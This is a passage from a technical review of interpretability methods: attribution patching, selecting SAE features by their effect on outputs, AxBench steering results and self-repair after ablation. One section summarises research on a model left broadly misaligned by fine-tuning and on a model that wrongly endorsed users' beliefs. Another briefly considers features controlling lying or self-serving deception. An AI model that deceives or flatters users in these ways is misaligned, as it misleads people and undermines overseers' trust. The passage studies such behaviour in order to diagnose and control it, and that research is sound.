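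For each selected feature, they compared the probe's slope β with the attribution of a one-unit push along the feature's decoder direction. They also ablated each feature on its own and compared the result with two predictions, one from the gradient on that prompt and one from the probe. Errors in the table are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Correct sign for ablations: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Mean error: gradient | Mean error: probe |
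|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's slope was therefore usually more than twenty times as large as the attribution. Noise in the slopes does not explain this, because the median share was higher than the observed one in all 20,000 simulations where the slope and the attribution differed only by noise. There is less evidence that probes get the direction of steering wrong. The slope and the attribution had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of features, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Among the 141 cases where both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

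For ablations, the probe's scores of 17% to 35% are worse than guessing, partly because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, which is common. Probes that average a feature over all positions rarely predicted zero, but they still predicted the effect poorly. Their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases and were typically 3 to 18 times its size.

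Steering tests with very small pushes mainly confirm that the code works. When the researchers pushed activations by a quarter of a standard deviation, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly, and it was closer than the probe's slope in all 380 cases. But a push that small changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1% in the typical case, so measuring its effect is nearly the same as measuring the gradient. A push as large as the feature's highest observed activation is a harder test, and the attribution had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the selected features, compared with 65% to 83% for the probe. At five times that size, the attribution was usually off by more than half its own value, which a later section discusses.

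Ablating the top-ranked feature for a task can have less effect than ablating one ranked much lower, as one prompt shows. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Of the 39 features that FDFI selected for the task, ablating the top-ranked one raised the probability only to 0.353, although this edit was four times as large as the next. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both effects well. It predicted 0.012 standard deviations for the top-ranked feature, compared with a measured 0.015, and 0.224 for the 23rd, compared with a measured 0.201. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the 23rd-ranked feature again had the larger effect, but it changed the answer's probability by less than 0.02. None of these ablations changed the model's preferred answer. The researchers chose the example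 afterwards, using a rule that required attribution to have done better than FDFI on the task, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence on how to choose features. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they selected up to ten features by each of several methods, then ablated each set as a whole on prompts they had not used to compute the attributions. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23, but the average advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. The comparison somewhat favours attribution, because attribution picked sets for their predicted ablation effect and the test measured ablation effects.

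### Attribution patching

Computing an attribution takes little compute because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks. A forward pass runs the model from input to output, then a backward pass works back from the output and computes the gradient for every activation on the way. One backward pass per prompt is enough to estimate the effect of any number of edits.

Researchers first used this as a shortcut for patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives the example of a sentence about John and Mary going to the store, which ends "John gave the bag to". The model should continue with "Mary". In a corrupted version Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher wants to know which activations from the first version would restore the answer "Mary" if copied into the second. Ordinary patching needs a new forward pass for each one. Attribution patching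 runs each version once, runs one backward pass on the corrupted version, and estimates every patch with

(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

This is the attribution for one prompt, where the edit is the difference between the two activations. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Exhaustive patching is hardly feasible for individual neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

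The estimates are not very reliable. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated and measured effects were only weakly related (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) and that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the two on fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects.

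Most of this error comes from curvature. If δ is the change in the activation and 𝓗 is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then

true effect = δ · gradient + ½ δᵀ𝓗δ + a smaller remainder

and attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network, not from the component that the researcher patches, so earlier corrections based on the component alone could not remove it. Their own method computes the second term with one more backward pass, and repeats the calculation in several steps if δ is large. With five steps it cut the error from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on sentences like the one about John and Mary. For factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the error only from 53% to 49%.

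Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important component. An attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes, so its gradient is nearly zero even if the patch would change the weight a lot. A component may also raise the output by one route and lower it by another. If the two effects almost cancel, a small error in one can make the estimated total many times too small. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to shorten the list of candidates, then checking the top ones with real patches.

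Those checks can also improve the estimates for components that nobody has patched. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and the estimates for those components tended to be wrong in the same way on other prompts. Learning these errors from a few exact measurements reduced the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%.

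Gradient-based estimates can be accurate on one model and inaccurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports almost no correlation (r = 0.089) between estimated and measured effects in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative. Even in the tests by Guo and colleagues, the correlation between predicted and measured ablation effects was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. A gradient is thus good evidence about the direction of a small, specific edit but weaker evidence about its size. Nanda found the approximation decent for small parts of the activation, such as the output of one attention head, but poor for the whole residual stream.

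### Behaviours without a gradient

Attribution requires an output that changes smoothly, such as the log-probability of an answer or the difference between the scores of two answers. Accuracy is unsuitable because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. As *how to use and interpret activation patching* notes, even a large effect leaves accuracy unchanged if it fails to cross a threshold. Most behaviours that matter for safety are also unsuitable, because a person or another model judges whether a whole reply is honest or harmful, and there is no gradient through that judgement or through the random sampling of words.

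Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, get round this by working with replies that the model has already written. They studied an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. From prompts that sometimes led to bad replies and sometimes to good ones, they collected 35 pairs. They then scored each SAE feature by

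−(g · d) ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is its average over many texts, d is the feature's decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the log-loss. The log-loss is low when the model assigns the reply a high probability. The score approximates how much less likely the reply would become if the feature returned to its average value. It is high only when the feature is unusually active and raising it makes the reply more likely. Subtracting the good reply's score from the bad reply's score shows how much more the feature favours the bad reply.

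One study compared the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution with the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second study, of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. These results are direct evidence that the difference between correlation and effect matters for safety-relevant behaviour as well as for naming capitals.

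The same feature ranked first in both studies and was also the strongest for steering towards either behaviour. It is normally most active on heated political argument, and amplifying it made replies provocative and aggressive. It may therefore increase misaligned replies by making the model inflammatory in general, which may not be the effect a developer wants to control.

Even with this method, attribution concerns only the probability of particular texts. Over a long task, a model's behaviour also depends on what it has already written and on how people and tools respond, so a slight change in one early word can alter everything after it or make no difference. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the answer and measuring the probability the model gave it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing let the steered models write new replies, but did not test whether attribution predicts behaviour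 over many turns or during a task.

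## Choosing features by their effect on the output

A sparse autoencoder feature's correlation with certain texts is a poor guide to its effect on the output. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, so they call one that is active on words about hair a hair feature and expect that amplifying it will make the model write about hair. The error in judging effect by correlation is largest for the features whose correlations look most promising. Guo and colleagues found that the steepest probe slopes were about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of a small push to the same features.

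A more direct approach is to amplify each feature and see which words become more likely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) turned this into a test that takes only one run of the model per feature.

### Features that detect words and features that produce them

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. To tell them apart, they first need a list of words that go with each feature. They get it from the logit lens, a tool that treats an activation from any layer as if it came from the last one:

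ℓ(x) = Uᵀ LN(x)

LN is the rescaling step the model applies before its output, and U is the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every token. For a feature, x is the decoder direction, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens are the feature's logit lens tokens.

For the input score, the researchers take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token that activates it most in each. If T is the set of these tokens and L is the set of logit lens tokens, then

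S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the strongest feature activation on that prompt. They then find the logit lens token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

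P = (1 − r/V) · p

S_out = P(feature amplified) − P(feature unchanged)

In practice, the rank has little effect on the output score. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996. The second term is close to zero because the logit lens tokens are unlikely to follow a neutral opening. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of the most likely logit lens token after amplification.

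One feature at layer 8 has various spellings of "primary" as its top logit lens tokens, and it activates on that word. Its input score is 0.822 and its output score is 0.000005. Arad and colleagues amplified it while the model continued the words "She saw a". At low strength the model wrote about a woman dressed in black, as it did without steering. At medium strength it wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school" over and over. Amplifying the feature seems to make the model continue as if it had just read the word "primary".

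A feature at layer 22 has spellings of "hair" as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but when the strength was too high, the model only repeated "hair".

The "primary" feature had a large effect at high strength despite its tiny output score. A feature with a low score therefore does not produce its own logit lens tokens, but it may still produce others. Some features with high scores on both measures also produce other tokens. Amplifying one whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

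### Scores at different depths

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 6,800 in all. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse pattern. Features in between mostly scored low on both. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features do intermediate processing tied neither to the most recent input words nor to the next word.

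The definitions may also contribute to the low scores in the middle. Both scores depend on the logit lens tokens, so a feature can score well only if its decoder direction corresponds to a set of words. A sarcasm feature, for example, might have no characteristic words and score near zero on both, however much it changed the reply.

To test whether the output score predicts steering, the researchers had the steered models continue 50 openings by up to 20 tokens each and counted how often the logit lens tokens appeared. Without any selection, these tokens appeared an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 times per text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference. Part of this gain comes simply from choosing later layers, where the unfiltered average was already about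 0.8.

This test is somewhat circular, because a feature that makes certain tokens likely after one prompt will probably make them appear after others. A better test would measure whether the model wrote about the intended concept and whether the reply was still good.

### The AxBench results

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark of this kind. For each of four layers in the two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the descriptions of SAE features on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. The steered model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept. Another language model then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

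score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score ranges from 0 to 2 and is zero if any part is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the same scoring in *Steering LLMs?*. In one of their tests, they steered a model with an "alcohol" feature and asked it for the French for "good evening". It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly. The answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

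Wu and colleagues used five of the ten instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the score. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. The detection figures below give the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. LoRA and LoReFT are light forms of fine-tuning. LoRA adds small trained matrices to the weights, and LoReFT trains an edit to the activations. All results are for Gemma 2 9B.

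| Method | Detection, layer 20 | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.940 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (explained below) | 0.966 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.955 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.631 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.924 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
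| Linear probe | 0.933 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| SAE, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | – | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The linear probe is one of the best detectors in the table and the worst steering method. Wu and colleagues also replaced each SAE feature with the one that best detected the concept in labelled texts. Across hundreds of concepts, this raised the detection score at layer 20 from 0.631 to 0.924 but did not improve steering.

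Arad and colleagues report that selecting features by output score makes SAE steering two to three times as good as in the results Wu and colleagues published, which were 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Without the filter, Arad and colleagues' own run scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Most of the improvement over the published score at layer 31 was therefore present before filtering.

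Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher because they sampled different instructions or because the judging model is unstable. Prompting scores have been much steadier. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a new prompting score of 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, almost the same as the original. The judge's instability is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

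The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the threshold, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. The filter doesn't help a developer who needs one of the excluded concepts. Even on the remaining concepts, SAE steering scored only about half as well as prompting.

### Later selection methods

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, dropped the word list. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its next token changes. Confidence is the negative average log-probability of the k likeliest tokens:

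C_k = −(1/k) · (sum of log p over the k likeliest tokens)

Wang and colleagues look for the features that change C_k most, in either direction. A feature like "primary" could pass this test, since it only has to change the predictions somehow. On average, the selected features steered 52.5% better than those chosen by output score. Some of that advantage may come from an extra step, in which they tried several groups of features and kept the best one for each SAE.

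Across 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between how easily an SAE's features can be described and how well it works for steering was only 0.30, and it disappeared when the comparison used only the selected features. Clear feature descriptions are therefore not much help in choosing an SAE for steering.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that SAEs had done badly on AxBench partly because their features had poor labels. They made new labels from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature–tag pairs. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

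On several forums, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, and well above the published scores for the difference of means. The claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines is therefore fair for some baselines, though prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is also loose, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested different layers and their tags are simpler than the AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the tags.

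Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that removing the output-score filter made their results only slightly worse. This suggests that features chosen with good labelled data can steer towards a topic fairly well without a causal test. It doesn't contradict Arad and colleagues, whose best results came from a threshold a hundred times stricter. Jørgensen and Hansen's method did not work on Llama 3.1 8B, and they describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

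SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and a ranking by activation may pick some and miss the rest. To address this, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) takes the top features from such a ranking and adds the nearest neighbours of each by cosine similarity. Less similar neighbours get less weight in the steering vector.

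Liu and colleagues added this step to four existing methods and tested each on two models and three tasks: sentiment, reducing toxic language, and choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only 1.2 percentage points and the largest was 4.5. The procedure uses no information about the features' effects on the output. Liu and colleagues did not run AxBench, so their results can't be compared directly with those for the output score.

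### COMPASS

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, October 2026) selects attention heads instead of SAE features. An attention head is one of the parallel units inside an attention block, and each adds its own contribution to the residual stream. The goal was for models to solve more maths problems when told to answer directly, without showing their working.

For each head, they take the difference of means between problems that the model gets right and problems that it gets wrong, scaled to length 1. Every head has such a direction θ, whether or not it has any influence on the answer. To estimate that influence, they compare the first words of right and wrong replies:

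Δp = (how often each token opens a right reply) − (how often it opens a wrong one)

score = (Uᵀ Δp) · (W σ θ)

U is again the output matrix, W is the matrix that carries the head's activation into the residual stream, and σ is the usual spread of the head's activations along θ. A high score means that pushing the head's activation along θ favours words that tend to begin correct answers. The formula ignores how later layers change the push, so the researchers compare heads only within a few neighbouring layers, which are among the last in the model. They steer the eight heads with the highest scores.

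The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The second column is for an earlier method that chooses heads by the accuracy of a probe and steers along the probe's direction.

| Model | No steering | Heads chosen by probe | COMPASS | Prompted to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
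| Gemma 4 12B | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 | 96.1 |

The two steering methods use different directions as well as different heads, so the table can't show how much choosing heads by their effect helps on its own. Dutta and colleagues tested this with Llama on 500 harder problems. Llama solved 40.8% without steering, 45.0% with the selected heads and 41.1% with random heads from the same layers. Pushing the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. The choice of heads helped in this test, but the advantage over random heads was only about 20 problems.

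Most correct replies opened with "To", as in "To find the total milk collected, we need to ...". That problem asks how much milk a farmer gets from 30 sheep when half give 1 kg each and half give 2 kg each. Without steering, Llama answered 15 kg, which counts only half the sheep. With steering, it wrote out the steps and got 45 kg. The direction separates right answers from wrong ones, but it seems to actually control whether the model works through the problem. One could check this by starting the reply with "To" and letting the unsteered model continue. If that worked as well as steering, the heads would matter mainly for the first word.

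### Learning a direction from its effect

All these methods choose among features or heads that already have a direction. Others train the direction itself to have the desired effect.

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to measure how steering changes a model's text. They generate many short passages with the steered model, run them through the unsteered model, and record each SAE feature's average activation. The effect of steering is the difference between these averages and those for passages generated without steering. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it produced the digits of years, so it mainly increased the activity of other features.

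SAE-targeted steering uses such measurements to work backwards from an effect to a direction. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear model that predicts the effect of any vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written M_j, is the direction that most increases feature j according to this model. The list b holds the effects that steering has regardless of direction, such as a rise in certain very common features. The vector for feature j is

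s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and the second term reduces those common side effects. In tests on nine topics, Chalnev and colleagues multiplied a score for the topic by a score for coherence, both between 0 and 1, and took the best result over all strengths. The targeted vectors averaged 0.360, compared with 0.217 for differences of means and 0.129 for the features' own decoder directions. For London, the decoder direction scored 0.006 and the targeted vector 0.538. The method can only aim at features that the SAE contains, however, and the researchers did not test it on safety-relevant behaviour.

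ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside AxBench, trains a single direction w both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It detects the concept at token i with

a_i = ReLU(h_i · w)

and steers by adding m·w to every activation, where m is the average of the k largest detections in the text. Training adjusts w to minimise

−(log-probability of example replies that contain the concept) + λ · (sum of the other detections)

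The first term rewards a direction that makes the model write such replies, and the second keeps the detector's output low on most tokens. ReFT-r1 scored highest of the steering methods in the original benchmark, averaging 0.543 over the four layers.

Training a vector for its effect on the output isn't enough to make it steer well. Wu and colleagues also trained a plain vector to make the same kind of replies likely, but without training it for detection, and it averaged 0.026, the lowest score of all. They suggest that learning detection and steering together may explain ReFT-r1's higher score. But they also fixed the length of ReFT-r1's direction and not the plain vector's, so the reason for the gap isn't clear.

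A steering direction can also be trained to reproduce the effect of a prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same replies through a model with and without a steering instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. Their method therefore adds α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z, where z is the direction and the ReLU term varies the strength by token. They trained it to reproduce the effects of prompts and report results that compare favourably with prompting on AxBench. If so, prompting's lead over earlier steering methods did not reflect an inherent limit on editing activations.

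Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, starts with a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, written as a small causal graph. For instance, the hypothesis might be that the model first computes a person's occupation and then uses that variable to predict their income. The method searches for the directions in the activations that carry the occupation. It runs the model on a text about a painter, but replaces the part of the activation along those directions with the corresponding part from a text about a lawyer. Training adjusts the directions until, across many pairs of texts, this swap changes the model's answer as the hypothesis predicts. The method's weakness is that the researcher has to think of the right variables first.

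In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) try to find the variables without specifying them in advance, by looking for concepts that must change for the behaviour to change. Suppose a model always predicts a high income for lawyers and a low one for painters, but for accountants its answer depends on gender. Getting from the kind of answer it gives for lawyers to the kind it gives for painters requires a change of occupation, but among accountants a change of gender is enough to change the answer. Goyal and colleagues sort a model's answers into such classes and train a small network to compress its activations into a few numbers. These numbers have to predict the class, and for any two classes there must be examples that differ in only one number.

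In a test with real biographies and simulated income predictions, the two numbers matched gender and occupation well. Goyal and colleagues scored how cleanly each number captured a single concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method scored 0.86 on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, while the best pair of SAE features scored 0.76, even though they used the true concepts to choose those features. They then applied the method to refusals, using only the probability that Llama would refuse each prompt. It produced one number they interpret as harmfulness and another they interpret as topic.

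None of these experiments edits the language model's activations, even though the concepts are called causal. The swap that defines a causal differentiating concept takes place in an assumed model of the behaviour, and Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work. For now, their method produces candidates for a causal test, much as a probe does.

### Words and dispositions

An output score measures whether a feature promotes particular words, but a developer concerned with safety usually wants to control a disposition or a decision. Sometimes promoting particular words is enough to control these. Opening a reply with "To" leads a model to work through the problem, and opening with "Unfortunately" makes a refusal likely. This may be why Galeone and colleagues could build a working refusal direction from the output weights for such words.

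A feature for lying is harder to find this way because lying has no fixed vocabulary. The false answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to another, so the feature would have to promote different words for different questions and would probably get a low output score. A feature that always promoted "no" could get a high score, but it would make the model answer some questions wrongly and others correctly.

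The neutral prompt also limits the test. A feature might affect whether a model deceives someone only when deception would benefit the model, and "In my experience," doesn't describe such a situation. Running the same test on prompts that do would help, but the researcher would still need to know which words to count.

Filtering by output score may also discard features from the most useful layers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* notes that, in earlier work, steering vectors usually worked best about halfway through the model. Arad and colleagues found features with low scores on both measures at a similar depth. If dispositions are easiest to change there, a strict threshold would remove many of the candidates worth testing.

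AxBench can't show whether this happens, because most of its concepts aren't dispositions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the Neuronpedia descriptions lean towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also objects that the concepts are often fine-grained and that the prompts aren't designed to test them. Making a model mention baseball in an answer about something else is a real test of control, but a very different one from making it admit a mistake.

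The obvious remedy is to let the steered model write whole replies and judge the behaviour itself. The main obstacle is the compute this takes. An output score takes one run of the model per feature, or about 16,000 runs for an SAE of the size Arad and colleagues used. When Chalnev and colleagues measured effects on written text for an SAE of the same size, they generated 896 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, about 470 million tokens in total. Measuring honesty or deception would require longer replies and a judge to read them, so a method that needs less compute has to shorten the list of features first. Intervention attribution is a better candidate for this than the output score because it can be computed for any reply the researcher supplies and doesn't depend on a fixed list of words.

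## How later layers absorb, repair or distort an intervention

An edit halfway through a 32-layer model passes through sixteen more layers before reaching the output. Those layers can cancel the edit, make up for something it removed, or respond in a way that no ordinary text would cause. An edit can therefore fail even when the model uses the representation, or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

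### Pushes too small to matter

To measure how strongly later layers react to a push, researchers turn an activation a little way towards some direction d:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

Here d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a, and θ is the angle of the turn. The formula changes the activation's direction but not its length. The researchers measure how far the activation near the end of the model has moved from its value without the edit. This difference is very small for small angles and becomes large only beyond some angle. Researchers call the range of angles where the difference stays small an activation plateau.

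In an informal experiment in 2026, researchers compared three kinds of direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. Differences of means, such as those between English and Mandarin versions of the same prompts, left the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions did. SAE features mostly behaved like random directions. In Qwen3, the output began to change at about the same angle as the internal activations, and at around 20 degrees about 80% of the output was Mandarin.

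Superposition may explain why a random direction has less effect than a good difference of means of the same length. To compute reliably, the model has to filter out the small, spurious projections that active features produce on one another. Suppose later units apply ReLU(x − 0.5) to the projection x on each feature, so projections below 0.5 have no effect. A push of length 1 along one feature gives an output of 0.5. A push of length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features has a projection of 0.1 on each, so every unit stays at zero. A random direction resembles the spread-out push, while a good difference of means is closer to the concentrated one.

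This account also predicts that a model should react more to a pure feature direction than to a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by fitting

response = F(w₁|f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · v|ᵖ)

where v is the push, f₁ and f₂ are the two directions, the weights w allow for the model's sensitivity to each, and F is some function. If p is 2, a mixture leaves the plateau as easily as a pure direction. If p is larger, the mixture needs a stronger push. In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30 for differences of means and 2.19 for the most active SAE features, compared with about 2.0 for random directions. The result for differences of means held in five other models.

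The effect is small, since with p = 2.3 an even mixture needs a push only about 5% stronger than a pure direction. It does qualify the poor results for SAE features in the informal experiment, because the exponent is calculated after adjusting for each direction's own sensitivity. A model can need a large push along an SAE direction and still treat that direction specially. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that plateaus may have another cause, such as the network pulling unusual activations back towards the region where natural ones lie.

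A gradient computed at the unedited activation measures the slope on the plateau, so it may miss changes beyond the plateau. This may be one reason attribution predicted the effects of very large pushes so poorly in Guo and colleagues' tests.

Later layers can also weaken an intervention. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the trace of an injected vector, measured along the vector's own direction, decayed exponentially over the following layers, so later blocks must write something that opposes it. The paper partly attributes the failure of late-layer injections to influence the output to this decay. That is not entirely convincing, because a late injection has the fewest layers left to weaken it.

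Some of this opposition exists without any edit. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tends to partly cancel the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, which means that if two contributions are equally long, the later one removes about a fifth of the earlier one. The correction grows roughly in proportion to the size of the previous layer's contribution, and it develops during pretraining.

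Patrawala and colleagues suggest this helps explain why steering often requires such strong amplification. But a steering vector differs from a layer's normal output, and they also found that layers reinforce some directions instead of correcting them. How much of the vector's effect survives should therefore depend on its direction.

### Repair after an ablation

When researchers ablate one component of a model, others often compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the history of this finding. Researchers saw backup attention heads take over in GPT-2 Small, and in 2023 McGrath and colleagues named a similar effect between layers the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to a few neurons and partly to the rescaling step before the output, which enlarges what remains if ablation has shortened the activation. They concluded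 that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out how much each kind of repair contributes. They used sentences like the earlier one that ends "John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary", and measured the score (or logit) of "Mary" minus that of "John". Some attention heads retrieve "Mary" from the text and raise its score. Later "copy-suppression" heads lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted. After ablating retrieval heads, Gupta and colleagues calculated

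harm = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads, R is the gain from weaker suppression, B is the net change in all other components, and N is the effect of rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32, other components 0.51, and rescaling the remaining 0.14.

They then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. The table shows results for the smallest and largest models, each after an ablation that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

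| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression before any ablation (logits) | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of the loss left after suppression weakens | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Final change in the score difference (logits) | +0.05 | −0.38 |

In the smallest model, other components slightly more than made up for the damage, so ablating these heads would suggest that they don't help the model choose "Mary". The largest model had less suppression to release, and its other components made up for less of the loss. Ablation may be a more accurate test of a head's contribution in large models, although this evidence comes from one task.

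Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They studied four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of just deleting the core's signal, they varied it by a dose λ, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the core has the value it would have for the opposite statement. The contribution of a downstream neuron or similar unit r then followed a straight line:

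E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. The unit normally contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so it opposes the verdict. When an ablation removes the core's signal, the unit contributes +0.5. It would then look like a backup that had switched on, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

A true backup would not respond until the core's signal fell below some level. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the effects at three doses and used them to predict the effects at two doses in between, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of 81 units, 68 had reliable slopes, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had chosen units linked to words about truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The copy-suppression heads also behave like counterweights, since they oppose the answer in the normal model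 and oppose it less when its signal is weaker.

Counterweights could also make steering less effective. Ahmad and colleagues did not test values of λ above 1, but if the linear trend continued there, strengthening the core's signal would also strengthen the opposition to it, which would cancel part of each increase.

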